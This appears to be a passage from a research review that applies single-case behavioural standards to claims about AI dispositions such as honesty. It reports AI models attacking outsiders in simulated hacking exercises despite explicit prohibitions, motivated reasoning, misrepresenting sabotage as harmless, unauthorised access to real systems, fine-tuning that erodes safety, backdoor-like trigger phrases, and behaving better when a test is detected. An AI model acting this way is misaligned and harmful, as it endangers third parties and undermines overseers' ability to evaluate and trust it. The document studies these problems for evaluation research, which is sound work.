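The researchers then added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), which is alarming after such a plain instruction. But the prohibition usually changed the model's behavior, while facts about the victim had not.

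### Why the answers and the actions differed

These results support extending Baer, Wolf and Risley's preference for actions over self-reports to AI models. Six of the seven models in the replays showed the same kind of gap. They frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

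The direct question may have worked as a prompt by making the model consider the maintainer, which it might not have done while trying to finish the exercise. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. If this explanation is right, the problem lies in what the model considers while working, and a developer who tested only its answers would miss it.

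Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 also engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of argument about the maintainer that they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding tool and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such tools would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than the other models, including some less capable ones, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let it carry on.

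The comparison with less capable models makes simple incompetence a less likely explanation. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence, since the maintainer really was human and arguments for a true conclusion are less likely to be clearly invalid. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know enough about how Anthropic trained the model to establish the cause.

An earlier test gave another model, Claude Mythos Preview, a work history in which it had already reasoned about sabotage. UK AISI found a discrepancy between the model's reasoning and its actions in 65% of the cases where it continued the sabotage, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models. Such discrepancies include reasoning about sabotage while presenting the work to the user as harmless.

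### One hundred new situations

The replays all began in the middle of one attack, so they could not show how common the behavior was. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore used 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the model had a permitted target and had already failed several times. They counted the runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model didn't go through with an attack, they also recorded the main reason it gave in its chain of thought.

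| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
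| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it identified practical obstacles, so it might attack if it were more capable or the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task. Many runs contained a mixture of reasons, so this difference is only indicative, but it makes Opus 5.5's zero more reassuring.

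Anthropic's alignment assessment rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, but in AISI's exercises Mythos 5 scored 60% and Opus 4.8 scored 8%. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its work, so its true rate may be higher. Even so, the general alignment rating was a poor guide to what the models would do in this kind of task.

### Did newer models improve, or notice the test?

Mythos 5.1 and the other Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less. They also mentioned much more often in their chain of thought that the exercise might be an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time, also less often than the newer models did.

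Either better training or evaluation awareness could explain the lower attack rates, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which is responsible. AISI's caution seems right because, unlike the OpenAI and Apollo researchers, it didn't change the models' awareness of being tested to see whether attacks increased. In its 100 exercises, it only observed how often the newer models mentioned a test.

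The improvement also looks smaller in other simulations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with an earlier Mythos model. In AISI's replays of the July attack, Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack. The 0.3% figure from one set of exercises is therefore not the model's general attack rate. The model may behave much worse when it finds an attack already under way than when it would have to start one itself, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

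A model can also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that its alignment is being tested. This could raise the attack rate, because a model that treats the victim as fictional has less reason to hold back. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overestimate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still count these attacks as violations because they went beyond the task, even if everything was simulated.

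More realistic tests would reduce both problems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues used test transcripts that the models could not reliably tell apart from real use. Testers have to check this again for each new model, because it may detect clues that the last one missed. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognizing tests, and Mythos Preview seemed even better at it than Opus 4.6, which came after Sonnet 4.5.

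Developers can also search records of what models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of these cases because it overlooked a set of exercises with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases that were similar or worse. This search covered far more situations than developers could stage, but many of the records came from tests and training, so it provides little evidence about how models behave when customers use them.

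### An outside review of Anthropic's conclusions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that appears everywhere from misalignment that depends on context. Anthropic considers unknown severe misalignment of the first kind very unlikely. For the second kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

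METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

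So their agreement provides little evidence that good dispositions had transferred. A toddler who can't open the front door is safe from traffic without having learned to stop at the curb. Once the child can reach the handle, the parents will need better evidence that the child is safe.

The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change during the company's review. Because of some examples in the internal version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

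### Long conversations and long tasks

A disposition may hold in a model's first answer but weaken later in the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. Many safety tests use only one question, so they can't detect this weakening.

Chen and colleagues ran their Petri conversations for one, three and five turns. The trained models were safer than the untrained ones at almost every length, so the gains lasted beyond the first answer. Five turns is still much shorter than an evening's conversation or a day-long programming task.

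In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in open models associated with their usual character as a helpful assistant, and tracked it over the course of simulated conversations. The models stayed close to this pattern when the conversation was about coding. They drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI, and were more likely to give harmful answers after drifting. A developer who tested only coding conversations might therefore conclude that conversation length makes no difference.

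Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar change during Mythos 5's long task. The further the model had got, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. They could see the change because they questioned the model at different points in the task.

### Does a disposition survive later training?

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further to make it better at a particular job. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, earlier research found that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training set is small and contains nothing harmful. Good behavior just after safety training is therefore weak evidence that the model will still behave well after a company fine-tunes it, for example to answer questions about mortgages.

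*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports such a loss. After researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Its honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict the answers it gives without pressure. The model kept about 82% of its original honesty score while its other answers became far worse, so neither measure alone would have described the damage well.

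The researchers then added a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to honesty in the original model. With one version of this method, the honesty score rose to 79.4%, above its original level, and the misaligned rate fell to 24.2%. The fine-tuning had apparently not erased the model's ability to answer honestly. Similarly, the children in Lovaas and colleagues' follow-up temporarily regained their skills when therapy resumed. But without this correction, the fine-tuned model would still give customers the worse answers.

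Developers can also measure when the damage occurs by saving copies of a model during fine-tuning and testing each one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models learned the new task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of task performance. Testing only the final model would have suggested that the two developed together.

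Undesirable dispositions can also last. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat stayed misaligned in agentic tasks after later safety training, even though its behavior in conversation had improved.

There is less evidence about whether good dispositions survive the long reinforcement learning that developers use to improve a model's abilities. Chen and colleagues trained their small models for only about 30 minutes and did not test whether the gains lasted through extensive training on other tasks. In a separate experiment, they trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But they measured this with the same kind of Petri test they had used to choose the examples, and they did not follow the model through further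 training.

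## Which single-case standards help in judging claims about AI dispositions?

Suppose a developer trains a model not to deceive people and announces that the training "cut deception from 20% to 1%". The 1% comes from tests that resemble the training data, mostly short conversations. The developer also tried the model on agentic tasks, where it uses tools such as email and a code editor, and found a smaller improvement:

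| Tests | Deception before training | Deception after training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling the training data | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Agentic tasks | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

transfer ratio = (20 − 12) / (20 − 1) = 8 / 19 ≈ 0.42

If nothing else changed, the top row shows that the training nearly eliminated deception in situations like those it covered. The bottom row shows that part of the effect carried over to agentic tasks, where the model still deceives someone in about one task in eight. These results don't justify calling the model honest without specifying the situations.

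As with the playground greetings, the ratio isn't enough by itself. A model whose rate fell from 2% to 0.1% on the training-like tests and from 2% to 1.2% on agentic tasks would also have a ratio of 0.42, but it would be much safer to use.

A pooled average would hide the problem. Suppose the developer ran 900 training-like tests and 100 agentic ones:

pooled rate after training = (900 × 1% + 100 × 12%) / 1,000 = 2.1%

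The drop "from 20% to 2.1%" is accurate, but 12 of the 21 remaining deceptions come from the agentic tests, which make up only a tenth of the total. With equal numbers of both kinds of test, the pooled rate would be 6.5%. The developer could therefore lower the rate from 6.5% to 2.1% by adding easy tests, without changing the model. A customer who uses the model only for agentic tasks should expect a rate of 12% regardless of the mix of tests.

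The single-case standards were not written for AI, so applying them to this claim takes some inference. Several fit well, but others are unnecessary or mean something different for a model than for a child.

### Did the honesty training cause the drop?

The developer can easily get a baseline by running the same tests on a copy of the model saved before training, but that copy may be the wrong comparison.

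Suppose that between the two measurements the developer also trained the model to use its tools better. A model that can finish a task has less reason to pretend that it has. To separate the two effects, the developer could train a comparison model on everything except the honesty examples. If that model deceives in 20% of the training-like tests and 15% of the agentic tasks, the honesty training accounts for only 3 of the 8 points:

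transfer ratio = (15 − 12) / (20 − 1) ≈ 0.16

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a change in training as the expected result of a training recipe with the change minus the expected result of the same recipe without it. By this standard, comparing a company's new model with last year's is weak evidence about any particular method. König and colleagues point out that newer models differ in both design and data, and that developers increasingly tune the data to resemble the benchmarks. The comparison can still help a customer choose between the two models.

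They also note that a full experiment of this kind is too expensive for the largest models, so researchers often run it on small ones and assume that the result holds for larger ones. Honesty training that comes late and takes little computing power is a partial exception, because the developer can repeat that part alone.

### Which situations do the tests represent?

"Agentic tasks" could mean anything from booking a table to running a company's accounts. Horner, Bellamy and Colvin advised defining all the situations where a behavior is wanted, then picking untrained examples from across that range. The developer's range might be tasks of up to a day, with email, code and payment tools, in which a lie could hide a mistake, please the user or finish the job sooner. Suppose a third of the tasks give the model a mistake to hide, and it deceives in 30% of those and 3% of the rest. The average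 is still 12%, but the developer now knows to work on the tasks where the model has a mistake to hide.

The tests should also include situations where the model ought to withhold information. A model that gives one customer's password to another would pass a test that only counted lies, just as someone who pressed the greeting device all day would pass a test that only counted missed greetings.

AI researchers may have a unit for how far a test lies from the training, which applied behavioral researchers lack. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines how harmful training on a narrow topic spreads to unrelated questions. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity on each test prompt before the training, and measured how similar it was to the average activity on the training prompts. The less similar a prompt was, the less the training tended to change the answer. If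 honesty training works the same way, which they didn't test, the developer could draw a generalization gradient with measured similarity on its horizontal axis.

The developer should also vary any cues that mark a test. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) does this for classic psychology experiments. In the "named" version, the prompt tells the model that it is taking part in, for example, a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity study. In the "blind" version, the same task appears as a routine exercise. The researchers also replaced textbook material with new material, such as strings of symbols instead of lines to compare, because a model may have read about the original. If the invented model deceived in 4% of agentic tasks that look like tests and 12% of those that don't, the 4% would be a poor guide to how it will behave with customers. This method only deals with cues that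 somebody has thought of, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't verify what was in the training data.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, compare unnoticed cues in AI tests to the case of Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic but was following unconscious signals from his owner. They also warn about the opposite mistake, citing dogs that appeared unable to track a hidden reward because the container it had traveled in distracted them. A deception test can go wrong in the same way if it counts a false statement as a lie when the model had misread a file.

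### What changes when the subject can be copied?

A developer who saves a copy of a model before training it can test the trained and untrained versions at the same time, so staggered starts and reversals are largely unnecessary for showing that the training caused a change.

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, improved on a famous animal experiment by comparing identical copies of a small language model. In the original, one dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, and its "yoked" partner received the same shocks whatever it did. Differences between the two dogs can bias the comparison, however many pairs a researcher tests. Schulz gave both copies in each pair the same rewards in a simple game, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster in all eight pairs.

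The copies gave different answers in the game, so practice could explain part of the difference in learning speed. In a second experiment, Schulz fixed the answers in advance, so that both copies trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. This control would be impossible with dogs, because nobody could make two of them behave identically for a whole experiment. The copy whose rewards followed its answers again learned faster, in all 16 pairs.

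Researchers can also copy a situation. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) saved 30 group games between AI agents at the start of each in-game day, then replayed each day with one speaker's language rewritten. The order of the replays didn't matter because nothing carried over from one to the next. But the model could respond differently to the same prompt, so the study also included replays with no rewriting to measure how much results varied by chance.

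Testing a model doesn't have to change its weights, so researchers can repeat baseline tests without teaching it honesty, whereas repeated playground probes might teach a child to say hello. Effects can still carry over within a conversation, because the model's earlier answers remain in the text it is reading. *MacBehaviour* (2024), a software package for experiments on language models, therefore lets researchers run either one trial per conversation or several in a row.

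Running thousands of tests is less informative than it sounds. Suppose the 12% comes from 1,000 runs, with 40 runs in each of 25 situations. If the model deceives every time in three of the situations and never in the other 22, the runs reveal little more about new situations than 25 single runs would:

95% interval if all 1,000 runs are independent: about 10% to 14%

95% interval if there are only 25 independent results: about 3% to 31%

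The reason, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), is that answers to the same prompt share its topic, difficulty and effect on the model. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes the extreme case as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The 60 road crossings on three days had the same weakness.

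### Going back to an old copy is not a withdrawal

When Nora's teacher stops giving her stickers, Nora still has everything she learned from the program, but when a developer restores a copy of a model from before the honesty training, the learning is gone. Deception is then certain to return to 20%, so the return can't show whether honesty lasts without reward.

To withdraw the reward, the developer would have to keep training the honest model with rewards that no longer depend on honesty. Schulz's experiment comes close to this. All the copies had already learned to answer "B, then A". Copies that were still rewarded for that answer gave it in 4,039 of 4,096 plays. The yoked copies, whose rewards did not depend on their answers, gave it in 634. Part of this decline occurred because starting with B carried a small penalty, which the yoked copies learned to avoid.

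A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so it won't gradually stop being honest when honesty goes unrewarded, as a child might. A developer who tests the same copy after six months and gets the same result has mostly confirmed that the weights haven't changed. A claim that honesty was maintained is informative only if the developer says what happened to the model between the tests.

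One possibility is a long conversation. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), researchers pressed models to accept false answers. In one comparison, all three models gave in more often when the pressure came in stages than when it came all at once, even though the conversations had the same length and number of turns.

Another is further training, whose effects vary by chance. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a fine-tuned model's harmfulness score could end at 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed. The seed is a number that sets chance details of training, such as the order of the examples. If a developer fine-tunes the honest model once and it stays honest, that result may therefore be due to chance.

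Current test scores may not reliably predict the effects of later training. Some of Schulz's faster learners started behind their twins on the new task. Schulz measured how fast the copies learned something new, not how easily they lost an old disposition, but the same caution seems reasonable for honesty. The developer could use the doubling schedule for both kinds of follow-up, testing honesty after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 turns of a conversation and after 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps of further training.

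Companies also say that a disposition lasts from one model to its successor. If the company trained the successor from scratch, this is replication with a new subject, not maintenance in the same one. Even a second model trained on the same data can have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that which prompts defeat a model's safety training depends much more on the particular run of its original training than on the data.

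### Is the case a model, a training run or a method?

Which standards help depends on the claim. If a developer says "this model rarely deceives people", the model is the case, and customers need tests in many situations. They don't need a second training run, because they will never use the model it produces. If the developer says "this method makes models honest", each training run is one case, so a single run is like a study with one child.

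*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) explicitly distinguishes replications from repeated measurements. Its unit of replication is a training run from one random starting point, and copies of the model saved during that run count as repeated measurements of it. A single-case researcher would likewise treat one child's sessions as repeated measurements of that child.

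Repeating a training run matters most when the test differs from the training. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), researchers trained a speech model six times, changing only the random seed. The six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings resembling the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings.

So imagine that the developer repeats the honesty training five times. Deception on the training-like tests falls to 1% every time, and the agentic results are one of these two sets:

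| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent method | 11% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| Inconsistent method | 3% | 8% | 12% | 17% | 20% | 12% |

Another company that uses the consistent method can expect roughly the same modest benefit. If it uses the inconsistent method, it might get a model that deceives in 3% of agentic tasks or one that hasn't improved on them at all. Publishing only Run 1 or only Run 5 would have been very misleading.

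A developer can't easily guess which kind of method they have. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that results varied between its runs about twice as much as the usual error bar suggested, and acknowledges that its comparisons of methods had treated this variation as zero. But *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 training runs of small language models and found them highly consistent apart from some outliers. Three to five runs would at least reveal a spread as wide as the one in the second row. The runs would still all start from the same original model, so the developer would also have to try other models before recommending the method to everyone.

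### Publishing the tests that failed

The developer in the example could have left out the agentic results, as researchers can leave out disappointing probes. If the developer had published its test plan first, readers would be able to see the omission. In the plan, it could promise to report every test and to claim transfer only if deception falls below 2% in each category of agentic task in at least four of five runs. The 12% result would then count as a failure.

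Some AI researchers already do something like this. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), a study of agents that learn to play video games, sets pass and fail criteria before most of its experiments and reports the outcome of every such test, including the failures. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) fixes in advance how it will interpret one of its comparisons and keeps all the trained runs in the main analysis, including those that struggled in training. Companies have more to lose from a published failure than these researchers do, so an outside tester should probably hold the plan.

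### Who already applies these methods to AI?

A few researchers have taken experiments from the study of learning and run them on models. Schulz's experiment with yoked copies is the closest to a single-case design, and *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* also includes a yoked comparison.

Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, reversed the rewards partway through a task. Four models played rock-paper-scissors and chose in each round whether to face Sam or Alex. One opponent was easy to beat for the first 40 rounds, when the model had a 70% chance of winning against that player, and the other was easy to beat for the next 40. When the prompt had described the first opponent as a weak player, all four models were less sensitive to the switch, much as people are when they follow a rule. The rewards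 were only text in a conversation and didn't train the models. A developer could use this design to test whether an honest model stays honest once lying is rewarded.

Other writers connect behavior analysis to AI without running such experiments. A blog post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, *reinforcement could end us* (2025), relates reinforcement in animals to autonomous AI. In a forum post, kade dale suggests that behavior analysts have a head start in alignment because reward hacking looks like a familiar problem, in which a learner finds the easiest route to a badly specified reward. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* proposes training techniques borrowed from work with animals, which is a separate matter from how to measure the result.

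In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) propose testing AI agents as behavioral scientists test other behaving systems. Researchers would change the environment in controlled ways and record how an agent reaches its result, as well as whether it does.

These comparisons between animals, people and models are the authors' own. The transfer ratio for deception, the different meanings of maintenance, and the idea of holding AI claims to the standards for generalization probes and follow-ups are inferences from research on people. AI research already uses comparison models, repeated runs and criteria set in advance. These practices seem to have come from statistics and other experimental sciences rather than from work with children.

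### Do standards from human learning apply to a trained network?

Training a language model differs from teaching a child to greet people, because the child learns from a few dozen rewards and has a body, a family and reasons to want company, while a developer changes the model's weights by calculation over thousands of examples. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) warns that assumptions taken from humans can limit research on language models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that human psychological assessments can't be applied directly to AI systems because their memory, training and motivation differ so much from a person's.

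This is a good reason not to assume that findings about people or animals apply to AI models. Training skills to 100% instead of 90% helped people remember them, but that doesn't show that honesty will last longer if a developer trains it to 100%. Schulz's results show how badly such a prediction can fail. In the original experiments, the yoked dogs did worse afterwards than dogs that had never been shocked, but Schulz's yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards in the game.

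The objection is much weaker against the standards themselves, because showing a cause requires a baseline, a comparison and a fair sample of situations, whatever the subject is. A farmer testing a fertilizer needs an untreated plot, even though wheat doesn't learn. Schulz could discover that models differ from dogs only because the design worked on both.

### Can tests of behavior miss what is going on inside?

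Two models could both deceive in 1% of tests, one because it avoids deceiving people and the other because it behaves well when it detects a test. Cherep and colleagues call this kind of situation equifinality, meaning that different processes lead to the same result. Evaluators can't distinguish the two models by this score, and the models may act very differently once customers use them.

In *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*, Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues (2025) applied a test from behavior analysis to neural networks. A person who learns to match A with B and B with C will often match A with C without being taught to, which psychologists take as a sign that the person treats the three as equivalent. Some of the networks scored highly on such untrained pairs, but so did a simple program the researchers had built to use only associations between items from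 its training. The high scores therefore did not prove that the networks had learned that the items were equivalent.

However, another behavioral comparison exposed the problem. Better tests can often separate two explanations, as when Rincover and Koegel moved the furniture to find out what controlled a child's responses. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly checks explanations of a model's behavior with experiments that change the supposed cause. Varying the cues that mark a test could help separate the explanations for the two models' 1% scores.

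Researchers could instead look inside the model, which is the aim of interpretability. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods for finding something like beliefs or intentions inside a model are too fragile and need grounding in behavior. Cherep and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, since researchers can identify a pattern with a behavioral test and then use interpretability to investigate how the model produces it. This view seems right, because a pattern of internal activity labeled "honesty" is hard to trust until a generalization probe shows that it predicts what the model does in situations that weren't used to find it.

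The objection remains strong for failures that no reasonable sample of situations would include, such as those in Betley and colleagues' model that misbehaved mainly when a particular phrase appeared. Even 3,000 independent tests with no deception put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day could still deceive people a thousand times a day. To rule out failures that rare, developers will also need evidence from inside the model, or safeguards that work even when the model is dishonest.
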